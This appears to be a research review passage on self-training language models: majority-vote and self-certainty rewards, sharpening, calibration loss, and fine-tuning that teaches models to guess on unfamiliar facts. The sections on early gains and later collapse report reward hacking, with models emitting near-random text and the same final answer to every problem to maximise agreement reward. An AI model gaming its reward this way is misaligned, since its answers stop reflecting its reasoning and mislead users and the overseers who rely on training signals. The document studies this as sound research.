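A majority vote avoids the question of taste because it only counts answers. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win, even though more samples usually improve an estimate. Suppose a model answers 1923 in 30% of its samples and the right year, 1911, in 25%, with the other 45% spread thinly over many other years. With 32 samples, 1923 gets more votes than 1911 about 60% of the time and fewer about 31% of the time, and the rest are ties. 1923 beats 1911 about 76% of the time with 128 samples and about 98% of the time with 1,024.

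Suppose 1923 wins every vote, and each round of training moves a tenth of every other answer's probability to 1923.

| Rounds of training | 1923 | 1911 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 22.5% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 75.6% | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 91.5% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

After 20 rounds, 91.5% of the samples give the same wrong year. By that measure, the model has become about three times as confident in the error. If 1911 had started at 30% and 1923 at 25%, the right year would have reached 91.5% instead. Voting makes the most common answer more common, so it helps a model whose most common answers are mostly right. For a model as weak on facts as Qwen-2 0.5B, the most common answer to most factual questions is probably wrong.

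Majority voting usually leaves out hedged answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) count only the samples from which their program can extract a final answer. This makes sense for mathematics, where a missing answer usually means a failed attempt. But if the same rule were applied to a question about a birth year, "I'm not sure when he was born" would not be counted because it contains no year. It would lose to "1923" even if the model wrote it more often.

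### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested voting over long training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with extra mathematical training, with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning it on a fixed set of accepted outputs. In each step the model answered 16 problems 32 times each, and every answer that matched the most frequent one for that problem earned a reward of 1. For comparison, they trained the same model with rewards for matching the true answers. They tested both versions on competition problems outside the training data.

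At its best, the model trained on votes roughly doubled its starting accuracy. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on true answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell steeply. The same thing happened with an easier set when the model trained on it for more than two passes.

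The reward jumped as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. They point out that this is an ideal solution to the task they had set. If a model gives one answer to everything, its answers to each problem always match, so it always earns the full reward. Learning to do this can be easier than learning hard mathematics.

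Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a smaller model doing this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards, and it improved for a while before collapsing after about 500 steps. They print two of its responses from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculated the 68.4 grams needed to prepare a sucrose solution. In the other, it reached the right expression for the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both problems. All its samples agreed on 0, so both responses earned the full reward. The examples cover only two problems, but Rahman and colleagues say the same final answer appeared regardless of the problem's content.

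The sums in those responses show that the model could still do the work, but training had made its final answer independent of that work. Total collapse is in one respect less dangerous than the stage before it, when wrong but plausible answers are becoming more uniform, because a user would quickly notice a model that answers 0 to everything.

Among the smaller models that Rahman and colleagues compared, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics specialist, improved with voting and kept its gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. The conditions were favourable because the experimenters had selected problems that each model solved at least once, but not always, in 16 attempts, which is impossible without an answer key. Voting did work for the base version of the Llama model, but only because they had first trained it on about 43,500 mathematics problems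 with written-out reasoning that led to correct answers. The gains were largest after further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay the collapse. Developers can stop training near the peak if they keep a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of DAPO was enough to find it. Training on the easiest third of the problems also held off the collapse, whether the experimenters chose them by true accuracy or by the size of the majority. A third method takes all the votes from the original model, so the model in training cannot change its own targets. This kept training stable and performed about as well as fresh votes. It also keeps every wrong majority answer as a target throughout training, which matters little when most majorities are right.

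### The model's own confidence as the reward

Unlike a vote, confidence can score any text, including a paragraph of biography, by using the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. One common version is self-certainty. In the form that Rahman and colleagues used, the reward for a response of T tokens is

r = (1/T) × Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's probability distribution over possible tokens at position i, U gives every token the same probability, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are. The reward is low when many tokens seem about equally likely and high when the model puts nearly all the probability on a few.

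Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The divergence is 0 when each has a probability of 50%, 0.51 when one has 90%, 1.61 at 99%, and 2.76 at 99.9%. These values are the same whether the favoured token is right or wrong. The divergence also has no upper limit, whereas the reward from a vote stops at 1 once all the samples agree.

The method therefore favours errors that a model already makes confidently. If the model has learned a stock sentence that wrongly puts Edmond Thorailler's birth in 1923, its probabilities are concentrated at almost every token and the sentence scores well. A response that compares 1911 with 1923 scores lower, even if it ends with the correct year, 1911, because it passes through several points where the model could plausibly continue in different ways. The reward favours correct answers only where the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is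 right. That is often the case in mathematics, but a small model can invent a date with high confidence.

Training with self-certainty as the only reward has raised accuracy. Zhao and colleagues did this with a method called INTUITOR. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) lists it among the label-free methods that often recover most of the gain from true answers on reasoning tasks. But the same kind of reward led to collapse in every setting Rahman and colleagues tested. Even the mathematics specialist that had done well with voting lost its accuracy after about 200 steps. The two results are consistent if the gains come early and the damage comes with longer training, as happened with votes.

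### The case for training on wrong votes

Wilson and colleagues dispute the arithmetic behind the 1923 table. That calculation treats each question as if training changed only the answer to that question, but all questions share the same parameters. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions and applies the total. In the models they tested, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote on one question therefore has little effect on the answer to that question. The effect of many wrong votes depends on whether their errors push in the same direction.

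Earlier researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, and the accuracy of its majority answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The question-by-question view cannot easily explain this gain, because if training only strengthened the leading answer to each question, wrong majorities would have stayed wrong.

To test their explanation, Wilson and colleagues computed the adjustments that voting and true answers would each produce from the same samples. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. They did this for five models of 1.7 to eight billion parameters. After correction for the chance effects of which questions were in the batch, the agreement between voting and true answers came out at 0.997 to 1.013. (Values slightly above 1 are sampling error.)

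They then varied the errors on purpose, using Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Agreement with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, about 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, about 20% reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, about 30% reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Reward model with three billion parameters | not applicable | 0.982 |
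| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.902 |

Reversing a fifth of the rewards at random did no harm to the direction of training. When the experimenters instead reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right, most of the agreement disappeared. Errors that follow a common rule add up across questions instead of cancelling out as random errors do. The reward model and self-certainty fall short for this reason, since each favours a particular kind of response on every question. On mathematics, though, the reward model fell only slightly short, which suggests that its preference for confident responses matters less where right and confident responses mostly coincide.

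Rahman and colleagues provide some independent support. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is close to planting wrong votes. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models learned nearly as well as they did with none replaced. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even at 70%, while Llama models began to do worse at 50%.

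Wilson and colleagues caution that the match holds for individual steps, but that full training runs gave different results. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B, training on votes had raised the share of problems on which the majority of 64 samples was right from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers had raised it to 84.5%. Training on votes raised the accuracy of a single sample by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. It therefore mostly made single samples agree with the majority.

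Their records also show overconfidence growing. At the start, the share of samples that agreed with the majority was 9 points higher than the share that were right. This gap stayed at 9 to 10 points when the reward was based on true answers, but grew to 15 when it was based on votes. Both runs were short, and the model's outputs became sharply more random after step 15 of the voting run, a phase that Wilson and colleagues did not analyse. The collapses that Shafayat and Rahman describe came hundreds of steps later. A model that answers 0 to every problem makes the same error on every question, and errors of this kind do not cancel out.

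### Whether the argument covers recalled facts

Wilson and colleagues tested only mathematics. They expect voting to fail where many questions share an error, as with widespread misconceptions, and where training returns to the same questions until the errors accumulate. A self-training loop that reuses a fixed pool of questions every round meets the second condition by design. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, with votes from the current model. They disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about which model should vote, because they found that votes from the original model gave much less of the benefit of true answers.

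Their formula suggests a more basic difficulty with facts. It gives the size R of the misdirected part of an adjustment, relative to the adjustment from true answers:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. The typical size of the error on such a question is s_e, and the typical size of the correct adjustment is s_g. The parameter ρ_e measures how far the errors from different questions push in the same direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the correct adjustments.

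In mathematics, ρ_e was close to zero, while ρ_g was about 0.02 on questions that Qwen3-4B mostly got right. Careful reasoning helps with almost any problem, so the correct adjustments partly agree and add up as the batch grows. If 30% of the majorities are wrong, the adjustments are equal in size, and the errors have no common direction, R is about 0.21 for a batch of 256 questions and gets closer to zero in larger batches.

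Facts probably have much less in common. Learning a French notary's correct birth year does not help a model learn an American lithographer's. If ρ_g is also zero, R is about 0.55 in the same example, and a larger batch does not reduce it. The errors may also share a direction, because the winning vote on every obscure question is a definite year, never an admission of ignorance. In that case, R grows with batch size. These conclusions are extrapolated from the formula, and nobody appears to have measured ρ_e or ρ_g for questions about recalled facts.

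The comparison also leaves out the questions that matter most here. Wilson and colleagues could compare the two rewards only on questions where the model's 16 samples included both right and wrong answers, which was 164 of the 256 in the main batch for Qwen3-4B. If every sample is wrong, a reward based on true answers gives training no direction, but a vote can still reward the most common wrong answer. A small model asked about little-known people would often be in this position, and voting would push it towards the invented year it already gives most often.

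## How training on accepted answers raises confidence

The filter determines which answers enter the training data, and the training step determines how far the model moves towards them. The training step alone does not make the model more confident on average. If the filter accepts everything, each training example makes one of the model's own answers more probable, but the average effect over possible examples is zero.

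### Why a model's own samples need not change it

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters in the direction that most increases log p(y), the logarithm of the probability of the training answer y. This direction is the gradient, written ∇ log p(y). If the model samples y from its own distribution, the average gradient is

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y) = Σ ∇p(y)

Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums cover all possible answers. In the first line, the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so p(y) cancels. The second line follows because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

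Suppose a model answers 1923 in 70% of its samples and 1911 in the other 30%. Training on a 1923 sample raises the raw score of 1923 by an amount proportional to 0.3, the difference between its current probability and 1. Training on a 1911 sample lowers that score by an amount proportional to 0.7, the current probability of 1923. The 1923 samples are more common but each changes the score less, so the average change is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero.

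Sumit and colleagues conclude from this argument that self-training does not necessarily sharpen a model, so any systematic sharpening needs a further cause. Possible causes include a filter with unequal acceptance rates and effects of the training step itself.

The argument covers only the average update, and chance can still move the model. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, analyses an idealised loop that draws a fixed number of samples in each round and fits the next distribution exactly to them. Each answer's share stays the same on average but varies randomly from round to round, and an answer that drops out of the sample never returns. Without outside data, all the probability eventually falls on a single answer, and the chance that it falls on a given answer equals that answer's original share.

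If a model starts by giving the right year 10% of the time on each of 1,000 questions, this process would leave it certain of the right year on about 100 of them and certain of a wrong answer on the other 900 or so. Its confidence would rise to 100% with no improvement in its accuracy of 10%.

The model's answers converge more slowly when each round uses more samples. With N samples per round, the chance that two of its answers disagree is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round, so with 32 samples it takes about 22 rounds to halve. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also treats repeated self-training as a random walk, with steps that get shorter as the sample size grows. Borkar also shows that a steady supply of outside data, however small, prevents the total collapse. Real fine-tuning does not fit each question's samples exactly, and thousands of questions share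 the same parameters, so some of the sampling noise probably cancels out. Measuring how much remains would require an experiment.

### Five rounds of self-training on a small model

Sumit and colleagues ran that experiment with their unfiltered loop on Qwen3-1.7B, drawing the 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In each round, the model trained for two passes on its single answer to each question, and the next round started from that trained model. They repeated the five rounds with three random seeds and tested the models on the 600 multiple-choice items, none of which overlapped with the training questions.

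| Measure | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC barely changed. The original model's mean confidence was already so high that it had little room to rise, and ECE increased by only 0.015. To correct for this, the experimenters calibrated the original model by temperature scaling and applied the same temperature to the model from round five. The later model's mean confidence was then 4.9 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

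The most confident answers also became less reliable. Among the 120 answers in the top fifth, mistakes rose from 16 to about 24. A user who trusts only those answers would see about 50% more mistakes, although overall accuracy is almost the same. AUROC barely reflects this because it gives every pair of right and wrong answers the same weight. Average precision gives more weight to the most confident answers, and it fell in all three runs by more than chance would explain.

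### A shift in temperature and a loss of ranking

Training can distort a model's confidence in two ways, and only one is easy to repair. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, and has 80% confidence in a right answer to one and 60% in a wrong answer to the other. If training doubles all its raw scores, its confidence rises to 94% and 69%. This change, called a temperature shift, leaves the right answer ranked higher, and dividing the scores by two reverses it. If training instead leaves both answers at 90%, the model's confidence no longer distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. Rescaling cannot restore this lost discrimination.

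In the standard loop, most of the change was a temperature shift. Sumit and colleagues corrected it in each round without new labels, using a method they call entropy matching. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and is zero when one option has all the probability. They chose each round's constant so that the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated original. After five rounds, this gave an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.089 for a constant fitted to the right answers. The method still needs labels once, to calibrate the original model.

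The old constant also gave an ECE of 0.090, so the correction was hardly necessary for the standard loop yet. It mattered more where confidence had moved further. When an eight-billion-parameter model was trained only on the datasets' reference answers, entropy matching reduced the ECE to 0.057, from 0.247 with the old constant. But rescaling cannot undo the extra mistakes among the most confident answers, because they come from a change in how the answers rank by confidence.

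Ordinary fine-tuning can damage the ranking faster than this. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested several ways of computing confidence after each of ten passes of fine-tuning. It used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well discarding the least confident answers removes the wrong ones. The ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next, and the best way of computing confidence changed as training went on. A check made after one pass may therefore no longer hold after the next.

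Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on another team's self-correction examples. Calibration worsened in an eight-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 but improved in the older Llama 2 7B. The researchers suspect that the examples did not suit the reasoning model. Since neither model trained on its own answers, these results are weaker evidence about self-training than those from Sumit and colleagues.

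### What made the model sharper

The standard loop differs from what the zero-gradient argument assumes in two ways. The first is top-p sampling, a common setting that cuts off unlikely tokens. At each step, the sampler keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, and chooses only among those. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always picks it. Training then never gets the rare, large pushes towards the alternatives that would offset the small, frequent pushes towards the most likely token.

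The share of steps at which the most likely token had a probability of at least 95% rose from 73% before the first round to 90% after five rounds. The effect reinforces itself because a model that concentrates probability on fewer tokens gives the sampler fewer alternatives, and training on the resulting data concentrates the probability further.

The second departure is that the model trains on the same answers twice. In the earlier example, with 1923 at 70% and 1911 at 30%, two sampled answers disagree 42% of the time. Suppose one pass over a sampled answer moves the model halfway towards always giving it. The chance of disagreement then falls to 31.5% on average. A second pass over the same answer lowers it to 18.4%, while a second pass over a freshly sampled answer would lower it only to 23.6%. Real training takes much smaller steps, but the direction is the same. The average share of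 1923 stays at 70% in every case, so the model becomes more certain without being right more often.

To separate the two causes, Sumit and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it wrote its training answers. The table shows the average share of this entropy that remained from one round to the next.

| Version of the loop | Passes per answer | Cuts off unlikely tokens | Entropy kept per round |
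|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | Yes | 79.5% |
| Exact sampling | 2 | No | 85.6% |
| Random half of the answers | 2 | Yes | 88.1% |
| Single pass | 1 | Yes | 94.4% |
| Single pass with exact sampling | 1 | No | 100.3% |

In the standard loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. Switching to a single pass reduced this loss more than removing the cut-off did. Because a single pass also means fewer training steps, the experiment included a version that trained twice on a random half of the answers. This version took as many steps as the single pass but lost more entropy, so repetition has an effect beyond the amount of training.

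With both departures removed, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the fifth. This fits the zero-gradient argument and suggests that the random wandering in Borkar's analysis was too weak to matter over five rounds. But the experimenters used only one seed each for this version and the one with exact sampling and two passes.

The version whose entropy stayed flat was still miscalibrated on the multiple-choice test, where its mean confidence ended 7.3 points below its accuracy. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently makes it more confident, while giving more weight to tokens it is unsure of makes it less confident. This explanation fits all their results, though they did not test it separately.

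### What the remedies changed

They also tested changes to the loop and to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They ran each version below with three seeds, and accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% in all of them. The second column gives mean confidence minus accuracy after five rounds, using the constant fitted to the original model.

| Version of the loop | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident fifth |
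|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| Random half of the answers | −0.3 | 0.721 | 81.7% |
| Single pass | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% |

Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 90%, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. Both methods and the single pass kept confidence close to accuracy, but none of the three clearly improved AUROC. The single pass did preserve average precision, at 0.781, and uses less compute than the standard loop.

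Developers may still have a reason to repeat their data. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), many passes over a few long reasoning examples worked better than fewer passes over more examples. After 16 passes, a seven-billion-parameter model had almost memorised its examples, whether there were 200 or 3,200 of them. Its loss on unseen examples rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its benchmark results improved. It also became more likely to finish its reasoning. A single pass may therefore keep confidence better calibrated but leave the model worse at reasoning, at least with examples of this kind.

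Focal loss gives more weight to tokens with lower predicted probability. It multiplies the loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is that probability. If γ is 2, a token at 90% gets a weight of 0.01 and a token at 50% gets 0.25. Focal loss improved the ranking of answers but made the model's confidence far too low. Most of this error was a temperature shift, so entropy matching reduced ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, about the level of the standard loop, while AUROC remained higher than the standard loop's (0.750 against 0.699). Sumit and colleagues recommend combining focal loss with entropy matching. With three seeds, though, they could not rule out that focal loss helps only because the model trains less.

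Training on two different samples per question also improved the ranking, presumably because the model learns from disagreement between its answers instead of fitting only one. In a single-seed run, training on four samples per question lowered confidence further, to 12.9 points below accuracy.

Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers is a standard defence against model collapse, the loss of variety and quality that can follow repeated training on generated text. Measured from a calibrated start, this left the model's confidence 19 points too low. Uncorrected ECE still fell by 0.072, because it improves whenever an overconfident model becomes less confident, even if the change goes too far. Here too, most of the error was a temperature shift, and entropy matching reduced ECE to 0.074.

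One version used a filter that kept the half of each round's answers in which the model was most confident, much as the self-certainty reward favours confident responses. Mean confidence ended 4.6 points above accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when a random half was kept. Entropy also fell faster. This is what the zero-gradient argument would suggest, since the filter selects the answers that are already sharpest. Sumit and colleagues call the result only a warning because it rests on a single seed and one selection rule. They also cite a proof by Fu and colleagues that a similar filter, which uses the original model to score several answers per question, prevents model collapse in a particular setting. A filter may preserve the model's abilities and still make it more overconfident.

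These experiments had no filter that favoured correct answers, so they do not show how the remedies would interact with a real source of improvement. The confidence figures also cover only multiple-choice options, not written names or dates. The closest evidence on written answers is the 60% fall in entropy on trivia questions that the model answered in its own words. But that figure combines right and wrong answers, so it does not show whether invented dates became more probable.

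The comparison of remedies also covers only one small model, the differences were modest, and there was no correction for the number of tests. Sumit and colleagues set out to test whether calibration degrades before accuracy, and one of their three runs supported this. They drew the distinction between temperature and ranking after seeing the data.

### Sharpening as a way to draw out knowledge

Sharpening can also be the purpose of self-training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the fact that a model cannot create new information by training on its own output, though it may contain knowledge that is hard to extract. They define sharpening as shifting a model's probability towards the responses it scores highest. In most of their analysis, the score is the probability of the whole response.

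Greedy decoding, the usual shortcut for finding the most probable response, takes the most probable token at each step, but it can miss that response. Suppose that a response can start with token A, at 60%, or token B, at 40%. A leads to two equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with A has a probability of 30%. B leads to only one, so that response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses the more probable response that starts with B. Once a single response has more than half of the probability, however, greedy decoding always finds it, so training that sharpens the model this far makes its most probable response easy to obtain.

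The method samples N responses per question, keeps the most probable of them and fine-tunes the model on the results. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the model's own probability as the filter. It works only if the model's most probable response overall is among the samples. Huang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of that response. A response with a probability of 1% takes about 100 samples on average to appear.

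With 50 samples per question, the fine-tuned models did better than the original models did with greedy decoding. Phi-3.5-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, improved its accuracy by a relative 19% on the MATH problems, 12% on logical deductions and 2% on grade-school mathematics. Mistral 7B improved by a relative 9% on MATH, though with a wide margin of error. The experimenters chose combinations of model and task that looked promising and reported the best point in each training run, so these figures indicate possible gains more than typical ones.

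These gains depend on right responses being more probable than wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that this tended to be true in every combination they checked, but their tasks were mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science, not the recall of obscure facts. They report accuracy and probability, which don't show whether the sharpened models were well calibrated. A fully sharpened model gives each of its responses a probability close to 1, so its confidence would be justified only if nearly all of them were right.

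### When the likely answer is not the true one

Sharpening without new evidence makes even a well-calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model has no record of someone's birth. It gives 1923 a probability of 12% and 22 other years 4% each, and over many such questions, these probabilities match how often each answer is right. The model's accuracy and average confidence on sampled answers are then both about 5%. After full sharpening, the model always gives the year that was most probable before. It is right 12% of the time, but its confidence is close to 100%. Accuracy has more than doubled, but overconfidence has risen from zero to about 88 percentage points.

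A model sometimes gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of such wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows the same problem on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the sources of the questions in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues. Many false answers had high certainty, and many right answers had lower certainty. In such cases, keeping the most probable answer can discard a correct answer that the model is able to give.

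A false response can also be more likely than a true one because it is shorter. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so each additional token can only reduce it. A four-token answer with 80% for each token has a probability of 41%, while a 12-token answer with 90% for each token has only 28%. A bare "1923." can therefore be more probable than a longer answer that expresses doubt, even if each token in the longer answer is more probable. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics, where taking more samples sometimes made GPT-3.5 worse because short responses with too little reasoning were selected. More samples also hurt Llama 3.2 3B on some tasks, which they attribute to its poor starting performance.

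In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues studied this process by training the base version of Qwen3-1.7B separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded responses to which the model assigned higher probability. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

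Training on an error did not always harm other answers. He and colleagues trained the model on six other problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training data still changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, and its most probable samples for both were already mostly right. Sharpening had carried over to problems where the model's probable answers were correct, which gives little reason to expect the same improvement on obscure facts.

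He and colleagues also trained the same model in longer runs on about 17,000 problems, using five rewards derived from its own outputs. With each reward, the model first improved and then got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found for majority voting, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training on majority votes also led to a collapse, but performance stayed stable when the experimenters removed the wrong votes, so the harm came mainly from the wrong targets rather than from training on the model's own answers. However, removing those targets requires an answer key.

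### Self-training on ordinary text

In the favourable experiments, the models answered chosen questions and a filter selected among many candidates. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) removed most of this structure in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They had OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters write general text, then trained them on it for three rounds of one billion tokens each. The models wrote either from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a text in their original training data.

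No setting improved the average score on six benchmarks. From an empty prompt, the seven-billion-parameter model's average fell from 59.9 to 58.6 over three rounds, and its Natural Questions score fell from 29.0 to 26.0. The larger model's average fell from 65.3 to 63.6. Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse, though the losses are small compared with the collapses in reinforcement learning.

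They also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The seven-billion-parameter model generated three times as much text as it needed, and they trained it for one round separately on the thirds with low, middle and high perplexity. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, none better than the original model's. Keeping the low-perplexity third resembles sharpening because it selects the text to which the model assigns the highest probability. With general text, it did not produce the gains that Huang and colleagues had found on problems with definite answers.

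To check that the training settings were not at fault, they trained the original models on one billion tokens of existing text instead of generated text. The smaller model improved, but the larger one's average stayed at 65.3 with one collection of text and fell to 65.1 with the other. The evidence that the generated text was at fault is therefore stronger for the smaller model. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also chose the original training text over the generated text more often. When the smaller model wrote from an empty prompt, GPT-4o chose the original text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

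Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains come from outside knowledge that people build into the process, such as carefully designed prompts and filters. Their experiments fit that view but do not test it directly, because they never added prompts or filters like these to their own loop.

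## How fine-tuning teaches a model to answer beyond its knowledge

Fine-tuning teaches a model a way of responding as well as content. Whether a small model answers a question about Edmond Thorailler with a year or with "I don't know" therefore depends on the answers in its training data. Training could make the model more confident in either response, so rising confidence does not explain why it gives a year. An example that pairs an obscure name with an exact date makes that date more probable after that name, and exact dates more probable after obscure names in general. A model that knows nothing about the person can learn the general pattern much more easily than the date.

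### The best blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what a model learns from such examples. They call an example unfamiliar if the model answered its question poorly before fine-tuning. The model then has few useful associations between question and answer, which makes the individual answers hard to learn. It can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The best single distribution of answers for all these questions is

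P* = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer of each one, and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" because it is the same whatever the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, it matches the mix of target answers among the unfamiliar examples. Their hypothesis is that the model also falls back on it when it meets unfamiliar questions after training.

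Suppose the unfamiliar examples are all questions about birth years, and the right answers are spread evenly over 50 years. The model starts with half of its probability on "I'm not sure" and 1% on each year, so its average loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. If it moves the hedge's probability to the years, each gets 2% and the loss falls to 3.91. The model learns to name a year every time without learning anyone's birth year. If a fifth of the target answers had been hedges, a model that couldn't tell which questions had hedged answers would have minimized its loss by keeping 20% of its probability on "I'm not sure".

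In one pair of experiments, Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two datasets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In both datasets, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In one, however, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on that dataset moved towards 50% B and 50% C, while the other model moved towards 25% for each letter.

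They also trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the right answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Adding expressions of doubt to the training data therefore does not help much unless they appear where the model lacks knowledge.

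The same pattern appears in longer answers. A model fine-tuned on reference plot summaries described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, as being about a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. For less familiar titles, its summaries were about as detailed, but more of the detail was false. Reinforcement learning raised the share of true claims from 45% to 80% for plots and from 47% to 64% for biographies when the reward model gave low scores to claims unfamiliar to it. With a reward model trained on another system's text, which overrated such claims, the shares reached only 54% and 53%. A reward model can therefore learn to guess too, giving unfamiliar answers high scores if most of the unfamiliar answers in its training data had high scores.

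### Facts learned late and at a cost

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts affects what it already knows. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers to each question using ten prompts, and counted the fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

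The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Including the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but it lowered accuracy when training continued. A model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% accuracy at its peak to 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

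A linear formula fits the test accuracy well across all the datasets and stages of training:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. If the model learns every example, the benefit and the harm cancel out when about 53% of the examples are known. For seven kinds of question that did not appear in training, the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, so learning where unfamiliar places are could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on its knowledge.

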